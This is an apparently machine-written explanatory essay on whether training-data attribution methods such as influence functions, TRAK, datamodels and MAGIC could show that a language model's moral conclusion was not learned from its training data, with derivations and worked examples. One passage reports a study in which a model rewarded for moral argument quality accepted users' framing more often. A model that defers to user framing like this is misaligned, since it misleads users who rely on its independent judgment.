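# Can training-data attribution show that a model's moral conclusion was not learned from its data?

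## What would it mean for a moral conclusion not to have been learned from the data?

Training-data attribution methods trace a machine-learning model's behaviour back to the documents in its training set. Each method scores every document by how much it affected one particular behaviour, such as the probability the model gives to a certain sentence. Engineers mostly use the high scores, which help them find mislabelled examples or trace a false claim to its source. But if a language model reaches a moral conclusion and no training document scores high for it, someone might take that as a sign that the model worked the conclusion out for itself. Whether that inference is justified depends first on what "learned from the data" means. The phrase has at least three meanings, and a conclusion can be learned from the data in one sense but not in another.

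### How a language model comes by its moral views

A language model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed it an enormous collection of books, web pages and forum posts, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Training reduces the loss, which is the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. Nothing in that formula concerns morality, but people argue about right and wrong all over the web, and a model will predict the next word of an argument about promises badly unless it learns how such arguments tend to go.

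Developers then fine-tune the model by training it in the same way on a much smaller set of example conversations that show the behaviour they want. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces its own replies, a human rater or another model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring replies more probable. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a study of activity inside one of Meta's models, describes the product of these stages as text that mimics human moral rationalization. It leaves open whether the training shapes anything beyond the surface of moral text.

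Moral content can enter at any stage of training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes eliciting moral judgments from pretrained models without human labels, by fine-tuning the models on labels they had generated themselves. The technique appears to work only for concepts that already stand out in the pretrained model, so its success suggests that the moral content was learned from the pretraining documents. Later stages also matter, and they make it less clear what counts as a source. If a rater prefers replies that are kind to animals, the data contains that preference as a score on a reply the model wrote, not as a document that argues for kindness.

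### Why anyone would want a certificate

The question matters because if a model only repeats human moral opinion, its agreement with that opinion is not an independent check on it. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, told New Humanist in 2024 that language models are mirrors of the human writing that goes into them. She said such a mirror can reflect only the past, because it has no other data, and so it cannot lead the way to new ways of living. Part of her case relied on the reasoning failures of models at the time, such as their muddled answers to an easy version of a river-crossing puzzle. That evidence dates quickly, but her point about where the moral content comes from does not depend on it.

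Researchers had argued over a similar point three years earlier. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) presented Delphi, a model they trained on a large bank of crowd-sourced moral judgments, which then judged situations outside the bank. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replied that the whole project rested on a category error, because crowd-sourced judgments without an ethical framework behind them are the wrong material for teaching a model morality.

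A little probability makes the circularity exact. Suppose most people already hold some moral claim C, and a model then outputs C as well. How far this should raise anyone's confidence in C depends on a ratio:

P(model outputs C | C is correct, people hold C) / P(model outputs C | C is mistaken, people hold C).

If the model repeats whatever view people hold, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and its agreement adds no evidence. Its disagreement also adds none if the model merely picked up a minority view from the writers of its documents or from its raters, because anyone who has already weighed those people's opinions should not weigh them again.

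Copying a conclusion does not make it false. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) imagine that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you have lost your justification for it, because the process that produced it does not track the truth. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, the subject of the paper, our values lack justification for the same reason, since they were shaped by natural selection, which does not track moral truth. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. But anyone who finds them at all persuasive has a second reason to care where a model's verdicts come from, since a model that copies human values also copies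 any flaws in them.

Some writers hope AI can do more than reflect human moral views. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) raises the possibility that AI systems could discover moral patterns, but also warns that learning from human ethical decisions risks perpetuating present biases. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that if very different approaches to building philosophical AI arrived at similar answers, this would be evidence that they were tracking the truth. He also expects AIs trained on human data to pick up many human intuitions, which he considers an advantage because an AI that feels no pain might otherwise fail to see that pain is bad. These two points are in tension. Systems trained on the same web data can converge because they are all right or because they all learned the same answer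 from that data, so their convergence is good evidence only to the extent that someone can rule out the shared source. This problem is more serious if AIs will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them, as Carlsmith expects in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, because nobody could then check the AIs' conclusions against known answers.

Some uses of AI in ethics don't need this kind of independence. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose that AI could improve human moral judgment by avoiding common sources of error such as ignorance, confusion and bias, and they use the allocation of donor kidneys as their test case. A system that applied people's own values without these errors would be useful even though everything in it came from them. Showing that a conclusion was not learned from the data matters to someone who wants to cite the model as additional evidence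 for that conclusion.

Two recent studies suggest that a model's behaviour is a poor guide to whether it learned a moral conclusion from its data, which is why the training data itself is of interest. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared models with human annotators and found that the strongest models largely matched the majority's verdicts but differed systematically in the reasons they gave. A model can therefore share a human verdict without having adopted the human reasons for it, and it may have learned the verdict from human data even if its reasons are unfamiliar. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model rewarded for the quality of its moral arguments committed to verdicts more readily and more stably, as a thinker with its own view might, but it also accepted the user's framing more often and was worse at identifying the morals of fables.

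### Three senses of "learned from the data"

In an invented case, a user asks a language model whether a promise made to an animal counts for anything, and the model concludes that such a promise binds the person who made it. In some of its training documents, people argue that promises bind because others rely on them. In other documents, people describe how animals come to rely on humans, as a dog does on whoever feeds it. The conclusion itself appears in none of the documents. Did the model learn it from the data?

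"Learned from the data" could mean that a document states the conclusion, that a document changed the output, or that the documents together imply the conclusion. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives formal definitions that separate the first meaning from the second. In the paper's notation, z is a stretch of the model's output together with the prompt, and s is a possible source. A function called an evaluator, v(z, s), returns a number for the extent to which s counts as a source of z.

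A corroborative evaluator compares the content of a document s with a sentence z. It returns 1 if s supports z and 0 if not, where "supports" may mean that s contains the same words, that z paraphrases something in s, or that z follows from s. The result does not depend on which model produced z, so the same documents would corroborate the same sentence from another model. A corroborating document need not have been in the training set.

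A contributive evaluator is about the model. It compares the model M trained on the full set D with a counterfactual model trained on D∖s, which is everything in D except s, and it returns a value between 0 and 1 for how important s was. A contributing document, then, is one whose presence in training changed the output. There are two ways to measure the change:

- Changes in loss. How much more or less probable does the original answer become when s is missing? Attribution research mostly works with this version. The measured behaviour, here the log-probability of the answer after the prompt, is the query, and its change on retraining without one document is that document's leave-one-out effect. Retraining a large model once per document is out of the question, so most methods, influence functions among them, only estimate it.
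- Changes in meaning. Does the retrained model's answer still support the original claim? Worledge and colleagues take the question "What is the diameter of the moon?", with the answer "3,475 kilometers". If the model without s answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the claim has gone and s contributed. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the claim stands and s did not contribute, however far the probability of the original wording has moved.

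For a moral conclusion, measuring how a training document affects the meaning of a model's answer is closer to what people want to know than measuring how it affects the wording. For example, a document that teaches a model to write "binds" instead of "obliges" changes the sentence without changing the verdict.

A document can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose the training set includes the collected replies of an advice columnist who always gives a firm verdict, and a model retrained without them answers the question about the animal with "some people would say so, others not". The replies contributed to the conclusion, though they contain nothing about promises or animals. Worledge and colleagues note that attribution methods flag training sources that are irrelevant to the content of the output. Now suppose, contrary to the stipulation, that one obscure blog post declares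 that promises to animals bind. The post corroborates the conclusion, but if a model retrained without the post still reaches that conclusion, the post did not contribute to it.

Neither definition covers joint implication, where sources support a conclusion together but not separately. The corroborative evaluator takes one source at a time. Worledge and colleagues allow several sources for one sentence by splitting it into clauses and finding a source for each, but the promise conclusion can't be split that way. If s₁ is a document on promises and reliance, and s₂ is one on animals that rely on people, neither supports the conclusion alone, so v(z, s₁) = 0 and v(z, s₂) = 0, but together they arguably do.

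The implication is only arguable. A critic can object that the dog relies on the person who feeds it and doesn't know that anyone promised anything, or that "others" in s₁ means only people. Accepting the step already requires a moral judgment. More generally, Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, doubts that truths in normative domains such as ethics are connected in the way optimists about language models assume, so that a model can fill gaps in its data from what the rest implies. If he is right, two careful people could read every training document and still disagree about whether the data implicitly contained the conclusion. Even if the premises did imply the conclusion, that wouldn't show that the model used them. Both could be in the training set while the verdict came from raters who liked replies that were kind to animals.

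### What a certificate would have to rule out

An investigator looking for a source of a model's moral conclusion needs to find only one. They use an attribution method to identify a candidate document, then check it, ideally by retraining the model without it. If the conclusion disappears, the search has succeeded, even if the method missed many other sources.

A certificate is evidence strong enough to rule out, with a known error rate, that a conclusion came from a specified set of documents. An attribution method misses a source when it gives a low score to a document that did contribute, so a search that finds no source means little until we know how often the method misses them. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that some single document was responsible is 50 per cent before the search, and that the method never flags a document that didn't contribute. If the method misses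 one source in five, finding none lowers the chance to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent. If it misses nine in ten, the chance falls only to about 47 per cent.

The miss rate is the share of true sources that a method fails to return, or one minus what Worledge and colleagues call attribution recall. Measuring it requires already knowing the true sources. In earlier work they cite, researchers created known sources by deliberately mislabelling some training examples, then counted how many the method recovered. Nobody has a list of the true sources of a moral conclusion that arose in ordinary training, and a miss rate measured on mislabelled examples may not hold for a scattered set of essays on promising.

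A certificate also needs a stated scope. It can cover any set of documents that someone can list, such as the complete works of one philosopher. The counterfactual definition extends easily to such a set: the conclusion was not learned from it if a model retrained without any of those documents still reaches the conclusion. The wording still needs care, because a model trained without the philosopher's books can learn her arguments from reviews, quotations and lecture notes.

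In the contributive sense, everything a language model says depends on its data, and no method could show otherwise. If the counterfactual test removes the entire training set, it leaves a model with random parameters that outputs noise and can't write English, let alone reach the conclusion about the animal. Someone who claims that a conclusion came from no document must therefore mean something weaker. They may mean that no document states it, which is true by stipulation in the promise case and can be checked by text search in a real one. They may mean that the documents do not imply it, which readers can debate by consulting the texts. Or they may mean that no single document or small group of documents made the difference between this verdict and another. Attribution scores could directly test only this last claim.

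## How does an attribution method score a document?

Most attribution methods estimate a document's leave-one-out effect, which an investigator could in principle measure directly by retraining the model without the document. Suppose the query is the log-probability of the answer "Yes, the promise binds" after the question about the animal. If it is −2.0 for the original model and −2.3 for a model trained from scratch without one essay, the essay's leave-one-out effect is −0.3, so the answer is about 26 per cent less probable without the essay.

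Pretraining corpora are too large for it to be possible to retrain the model without each document in turn. C4, a public collection of web text, holds 365 million passages in the English version used in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). Even if each training run took only an hour, which is far too optimistic, computing every leave-one-out effect would take one machine more than 40,000 years.

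Randomness in training also makes each measurement noisy. Developers start from random parameter values and feed in the documents in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) divides the error of any prediction into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from this randomness, which no method can trace to the data. An investigator who wants to measure one document's effect must therefore average over many runs with it and many without it, or hold every random choice fixed so that only the data differ. *MAGIC* holds the choices fixed, so its results apply to one specific model, not to the average of the models that the same training procedure could produce.

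Leave-one-out effects also give little information about how documents act together. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source library of attribution methods, that the Shapley value would in principle solve this problem exactly. It averages a document's effect over all selections of the other documents. But computing it requires a training run for every subset of the data, which means more than a million runs for 20 documents. The practical methods in the library instead estimate leave-one-out effects and assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each member.

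### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates a leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. Statisticians have used the technique since the 1970s to study how sensitive an estimate is to individual data points, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks. The method uses calculus to work out how the model would respond to a tiny change in a document's training weight, then extrapolates that response linearly to a weight of zero. The derivation here follows *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023).

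Let the training set contain N documents z₁ to z_N, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on document z when the model has parameters θ. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

If we give one document z extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead of J(θ). The best parameters then depend on ε, so we write them as θ*(ε). Setting ε = 1/N adds a second copy of the document, and setting ε = −1/N removes it.

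At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, which gives

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to 0. The result is

H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and so dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

This is the rate at which the parameters shift as the document gains weight. The chain rule turns it into a rate of change for the query f(θ), which in this case is the log-probability of the answer:

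I(z) = df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The influence I(z) has three ingredients:

- ∇L(z, θ*), the document gradient. Its negative is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the document more probable.
- H, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of J. It measures how sharply the average loss over the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from the optimum. Multiplying by its inverse allows large shifts in flat directions and only small ones in steep directions. The same push moves a parameter 10,000 times as far where the curvature is 0.01 as where it is 100.
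- ∇f(θ*), the query gradient, which records how the query responds to a small change in each parameter.

A positive influence means that extra weight on the document raises the query's value, so removing the document should lower it. Removal corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is −I(z)/N. The sign convention varies between papers. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) measures the loss on a test example. This loss falls when the answer becomes more probable, so a helpful document has a negative influence.

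### A model with one parameter

The formula is easiest to check on a model with a single parameter, θ, trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimising the average of ½(z − θ)². The minimum is at the mean, so θ* = 4. The query is θ itself.

The gradient of the loss on the data point 10 is θ* − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1, because the slope of each loss rises by one for every unit θ moves, and the query gradient is also 1. The influence of 10 is therefore −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6, so removing that point should change the mean by −6/5 = −1.2. But the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, so the actual change is −1.5.

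The gap arises because the influence function is a linear approximation to a curved response. Adding weight ε to the data point 10 moves the mean by exactly 6ε/(1 + ε), whereas the influence function predicts 6ε. Removing the point corresponds to ε = −1/5, which moves the mean by −1.2/0.8 = −1.5 rather than the predicted −1.2. The formula holds the curvature of the loss at its original value of 1, but removing one of the five points reduces it by a fifth, so the mean moves further than predicted. With a million data points, the relative error would be about one part in a million.

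The effect of removing a group of data points is harder to predict. The data point 4 has an influence of zero because it equals the mean, and removing it alone does leave the mean at 4. But once 10 has been removed, removing 4 as well lowers the mean from 2.5 to 2. Adding the two influence scores gives a predicted change of −1.2 for the pair, while the true change is −2. So a data point can have an influence of zero, and even a true leave-one-out effect of zero, and still change the result when another point is also removed.

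The derivation assumes that the parameters have a single best setting and that training has reached it. Large neural networks have many equally good settings, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. The Hessian H may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation to H that has no downward curvature, and λI adds a constant amount of curvature, called damping, in every direction.

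Damping makes the calculation stable but shrinks the estimates towards zero. Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer of the network to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. The same rule would turn the −1.2 in the example into about −1.09. The shrinkage is much stronger in flat directions. Where the curvature is 0.01, a damping of 0.1 divides the estimated shift by eleven. The damped formula also approximates the effect of changing the document's weight while a penalty keeps the parameters and outputs close to those of the trained model, rather than the effect of full retraining. A later section covers the evidence on how much this matters in practice.

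### Scoring documents by their gradients

The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion parameters, so its Hessian has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. No computer can store that matrix, let alone invert it. The product of the query gradient and the inverse matrix is a vector that is the same for every document, so an investigator computes it only once per query. Each document then needs only its own gradient and a dot product with the query's vector, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Koh and Liang's original approach found the query's vector by repeated small corrections, but this often took thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

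Gradient-similarity methods avoid the problem by leaving out the curvature altogether. They score a document by −∇f · ∇L(z), which is large when a training step on the document moves the parameters in a direction that also raises the query. The justification comes from a single step of training. If the learning rate is η, a step on document z changes the parameters by −η∇L(z), and so it changes the query by about −η∇f · ∇L(z). TracIn, the method of Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up such terms over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training:

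TracIn(z) = −Σₜ ηₜ ∇f(θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ).

TracIn works with any model trained by gradient descent and doesn't require inverting a matrix. As the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, it keeps the training set fixed and follows the model through training, so its sum differs from a leave-one-out effect. It credits a document with the immediate effect of the steps taken on it, even if later documents would have had the same effect in its absence. Its ideal form also assumes that the model trains on one document at a time, whereas real training uses batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that using only a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that a few unusual documents have very large gradients, which inflates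 their scores. Dividing each gradient by its length removes that distortion, but it also removes any information about how strongly the document affected the model.

EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues adapted to influence functions, approximates the curvature separately for each layer of the network. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix has 10¹² entries. EK-FAC approximates this block using two matrices with a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The algorithm then finds the main directions of the combined matrix and remeasures how much the gradients vary along each, which corrects part of the approximation error. After this one-time fitting, computing the vector for a new query takes only a few matrix multiplications.

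The shortcut ignores any curvature that links parameters in different layers. Grosse and colleagues also scored only the layers that process each token separately, and held fixed the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. They say this probably misses some patterns of influence. Their scores cover only pretraining, so they could not show that a verdict came from fine-tuning or from raters.

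The larger remaining expense is computing a gradient for every candidate document. Grosse and colleagues estimated that doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would cost about as much as pretraining itself, which ran to millions of dollars, and a naive calculation would repeat that expense for every query. They tried two remedies. One was to filter the corpus with a standard search technique that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, and to compute gradients only for the top 10,000. They warn that this hides cases where the model generalises between texts that are related in meaning but share few words. In the promise case, the filter might exclude a passage about a dog waiting at its food bowl.

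The other remedy was to compress the query vectors so that hundreds fit in memory at once, then score unfiltered documents against all of them in a single pass. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each, which was a fraction of the corpus, and they acknowledge that they probably missed more influential sequences. Documents outside the scan have no score, so if a source is missing from the resulting list, that doesn't show that the rest of the corpus would score low.

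### Compressing the gradients

Another way to cover more of the corpus is to shrink the gradients. *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces it to a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. A curvature-like matrix is then small enough to invert directly. The method treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near the trained model, and averages the scores over several models or checkpoints. With k models or checkpoints, N training documents and n queries, it needs k(N + n) gradients.

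Compression makes small scores especially unreliable. When a standard random projection reduces each gradient to 1,024 numbers, the error in a dot product is typically about 3 per cent of the product of the two gradients' lengths. That hardly affects the score of a document whose gradient points almost the same way as the query's. But if a document's true dot product is only 1 per cent of that product, its score could come out as positive, negative or zero. The error is therefore a bigger problem for showing that a document had no effect than for finding the strongest sources.

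*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing* applies a gradient-based method, TrackStar, at the scale of pretraining, to a model with 8 billion parameters trained on the English C4 collection, about 160 billion tokens. TrackStar stores a compressed gradient for every candidate passage, estimates the curvature in a single pass, and compares each query with all the candidates without filtering them by shared words. The computation grows in proportion to the size of the model and of the data. As implemented in Quirke and colleagues' library, TrackStar also rescales gradients to length one, so the score reflects how well the directions of the two gradients match and no longer estimates how much the log-probability would change if the passage were missing.

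### Fitting a predictor to many retrained models

Datamodels take the opposite approach and learn from actual retraining. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train a large number of models on random subsets of the data, record the query for each model, and fit a linear regression that predicts the query from which documents were in the subset. They begin by choosing a fraction α, such as one half, and drawing m random subsets that each contain that fraction of the N documents. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if document j is in subset i and 0 if it is not, and let yᵢ be the query measured on the model trained on subset i. The datamodel consists of the weights w₁ to w_N and the constant b that minimise

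(1/m) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The first part is the average squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty on the total size of the weights, with its strength λ chosen using a separate set of trained models. The predicted effect of removing any group of documents is minus the sum of their weights. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, the documents were images, and y was a classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong label. For a language model, y could be the log-probability of an answer.

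The regression has one unknown weight per document, so it needs a great many examples, and each example is a trained model. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data and another 1.5 million on random tenths. The same models can be reused for any number of queries. Training this many was possible because each half-data model took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day. But a large language model takes weeks or months to pretrain, and nobody could repeat that hundreds of thousands of times.

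A datamodel weight can capture influence that a leave-one-out effect misses. Suppose an essay appears twice in the training set and either copy is enough to teach the model its conclusion. Removing one copy from the full set changes nothing. But random halves of the data often include one copy without the other, so the regression can detect each copy's influence.

Zero weights require more careful interpretation. The penalty reflects an assumption that most training examples do not matter to a given prediction, and it sets a document's weight to exactly zero unless a non-zero weight improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Ilyas and colleagues got worse predictions from 300,000 models without the penalty than from 10,000 models with a well-chosen one. A zero therefore partly reflects how they fitted the datamodel, and a document with a small real effect can easily receive one.

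### Differentiating through the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model. Unrolled differentiation treats the whole training run as one calculation and computes how the result depends on each document's weight. If document z slightly changes the parameters at one step, each later step multiplies that change by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and H is the curvature at that step. In the one-parameter example the curvature is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each later step keeps 90 per cent of the change, and about 12 per cent is left after 20 steps. In a direction with curvature 0.01, about 98 per cent would be left. A document's effect therefore depends on when it appears in training and on the steps that follow, which the finished model alone cannot show.

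Following every document through millions of steps would take an enormous amount of computation, so SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), approximates the calculation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and assumes that the curvature and the gradients behave the same way throughout each one. It therefore misses any change within a segment, though it can account for changes in the learning rate and for a document's position in training. It also needs checkpoints saved during the run. Developers of open models often release only the final version, and Quirke and colleagues note that outsiders can then apply such methods only to fine-tuning they do themselves.

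Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the derivative without SOURCE's approximation. It starts from the query gradient at the end of training and works backwards. At each step it reloads the model's state and the batch of documents, computes how much each document's weight contributed to the query through that step, and carries the gradient back to the previous state. A document's influence is the sum of these contributions. In practice, this takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and an investigator has to repeat it for every query.

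*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward passes needed when there are many queries. One pass can process a weighted combination of queries instead of a single query, and the paper reconstructs approximate scores for 500 queries from 50 or 100 such passes.

MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in a document's weight produces a well-behaved change in the result. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by treating the model after its first few hundred steps as the starting point, but the scores then leave out anything the model learned during those steps. Even an exact derivative only approximates the effect of removing a document. For example, if we remove 10 from the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the derivative gives a change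 in the mean of −1.2, but the true change is −1.5. Ilyas and Engstrom saw the same kind of error in their tests, where MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as they removed larger shares of the data.

### How researchers grade the scores

Researchers often test an attribution method with the linear datamodeling score. They remove a random share of the training set, often 1 or 5 per cent, retrain the model on the rest, and record how the query changes. They repeat this for many random subsets. For each subset, the method predicts a change by adding up the estimated effects of the removed documents. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and the actual changes, usually averaged over many queries. To calculate it, researchers rank the n subsets by predicted change and by actual change, find the difference d between the two ranks of each subset, and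 compute

1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)).

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

An invented example with four documents, A to D, shows what this rewards. Suppose that removing them changes the log-probability of an answer by −2, −1, −0.5 and −0.25, and that these effects simply add up. One method estimates −0.020, −0.010, −0.005 and 0. Another estimates −1, −2, −0.5 and −0.25, so it is right about C and D but has confused A with B. An investigator tests both by removing the documents in pairs:

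| Documents removed | Change after retraining | First method's prediction | Second method's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −3.00 | −0.030 | −3.00 |
| A and C | −2.50 | −0.025 | −1.50 |
| A and D | −2.25 | −0.020 | −1.25 |
| B and C | −1.50 | −0.015 | −2.50 |
| B and D | −1.25 | −0.010 | −2.25 |
| C and D | −0.75 | −0.005 | −0.75 |

The first method puts all six pairs in the right order and gets a perfect score of 1. But its estimates for A, B and C are a hundred times too small, and it estimates that D has no effect, although removing D makes the answer about 22 per cent less probable. The second method's estimates are all on the right scale, and two are exactly right, but it puts four pairs in the wrong order and scores 0.54.

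Errors of scale also occur in practice. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC before plotting them against the results of retraining, because the predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. Chen and colleagues treat approximating the exact influence values and achieving a high linear datamodeling score as separate goals, and they needed a different algorithm for each. On CIFAR-10, the algorithm with the better ordering had the larger numerical error, partly because their error measure gives more weight to queries with large influences.

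The linear datamodeling score is also a weak test of how well a method scores any single document. Chen and colleagues retrained 300 models for each share of the data they removed, so when they removed 1 per cent, a given document was missing from only about three models. If a method were perfect except that it gave zero to one document whose removal would have an enormous effect, it would misrank the three subsets without that document. Even if it put all three at the opposite end of the ranking, its linear datamodeling score would fall only from 1 to about 0.94. A method can therefore have a high linear datamodeling score and still give a low score to a document with an enormous effect.

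The table below compares the methods, with the largest application of each in the works cited above.

| Method | What the score estimates | Main cost | Largest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, including TracIn | Immediate effect of training steps on the document | One gradient per document and checkpoint | Language model with 810 million parameters, as a baseline in Grosse and colleagues |
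| EK-FAC | Change in the query if the document's weight changed while the model stayed close to its trained state | One curvature fit per model, then one gradient per document | Language model with 52 billion parameters and at least 10 million sequences, in Grosse and colleagues |
| TRAK | Influence in a linear approximation of the model | One compressed gradient per document for each of several models or checkpoints | Fine-tuning of a model with about 2 billion parameters, as a baseline in Ilyas and Engstrom |
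| TrackStar | Match between the directions of the query's and the document's gradients, adjusted for curvature | One compressed gradient per document | Language model with 8 billion parameters and 365 million passages, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* |
| Datamodels | Average effect of including the document in random subsets of the data | Hundreds of thousands of training runs | Image classifiers trained on subsets of 50,000 images, in Ilyas and colleagues |
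| SOURCE | Derivative of the query through a simplified version of the training run | A curvature fit and gradients for each segment of training | Fine-tuning of GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters, in Quirke and colleagues |
| MAGIC | Exact derivative of the query through the training run | Three to five training runs per query | Fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens, in Quirke and colleagues |

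## Can a moral conclusion be turned into something these methods measure?

Every attribution method starts from a query, which must be a number that the model's parameters determine. Influence functions and methods that differentiate through training use the gradient of this number, so it must also vary smoothly with the parameters. A moral conclusion is a proposition rather than a number, and a model can word it in many ways, support it with different reasons, and assert it with more or less confidence. An investigator therefore has to choose a stand-in that meets these conditions, such as the log-probability of a sentence, and that choice affects which documents score high.

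### Four queries for the promise example

The simplest measurable substitute for a moral conclusion is the log-probability of one sentence that states it, such as "The promise binds". This is a sum over tokens, so it depends on the choice of wording, such as "binds" over "holds", as well as on the conclusion. Suppose that removing a document lowers the probability of "The promise binds" from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises the probability of "You have to keep your word" from 0.1 to 0.3. The model's conclusion has not changed, but the log-probability of the first sentence has fallen by log 3, about 1.1, so the document looks like an important source of the conclusion.

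Averaging the log-probabilities of several paraphrases reduces this problem. In the example, the average for the two sentences stays the same. The average is easy to calculate because a document's influence on it is the average of the document's influences on the separate wordings. But a document can still raise the average through anything the paraphrases have in common, such as their subject. A dog-care manual may make every sentence about people and their dogs more probable, including sentences that deny the conclusion.

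A margin deals with this by subtracting the log-probability of the denial:

log p("The promise binds") − log p("The promise does not bind").

Anything that raises the log-probability of both sentences by the same amount cancels out. The table below uses invented numbers to show how each log-probability changes when one document is left out of training.

| Document removed | "The promise binds" | "You have to keep your word" | "The promise does not bind" | Average of the two affirmative sentences | Margin |
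|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal glossary | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Advice columnist's replies | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Dog-care manual | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Essay on promises and reliance | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

If the query is the single sentence, the glossary matters most and the essay least. If the query is the average over paraphrases, the columnist matters most and the essay still matters least. If the query is the margin, only the essay matters.

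The margin between yes and no comes closest to measuring the verdict, but its value of zero for the columnist's firm replies is misleading. Those replies taught the model to give a verdict at all, but they don't change the margin because they make yes and no more likely by the same amount. To detect their contribution, the investigator would need another margin, between a firm verdict and a noncommittal answer.

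The remaining option is to measure the model's internal state. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations, and some properties of the text correspond to a direction in the space of such lists. An investigator could collect texts that treat promises to animals as binding and texts that do not, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish them using only the activations. If v is the probe's direction and a(x, θ) is the list of activations when the model reads the question x, the query is the dot product v · a(x, θ). This quantity varies smoothly with the parameters and is not tied to any one wording. Documents that push the activations along v would score high, so the meaning of the scores depends on what v represents. If the texts that treat the promises as binding also happen to be warmer towards animals, v may track warmth,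 and memoirs about pets would then score high. The activations can also shift without changing the model's answer.

### Influence depends on three choices

The query is only one of the choices that define influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, list three: the behaviour B, the intervention on the training example, and the training process that produces the counterfactual model. An example's influence on B is the expected value of

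B(counterfactual model) − B(original model).

The intervention might remove the example or give it extra weight, and the training process might be full retraining or a single further step. Two methods that differ in any of these choices target different quantities. Li and colleagues call this specification mismatch. Approximation error is a separate problem, the error in a method's estimate of the quantity it targets.

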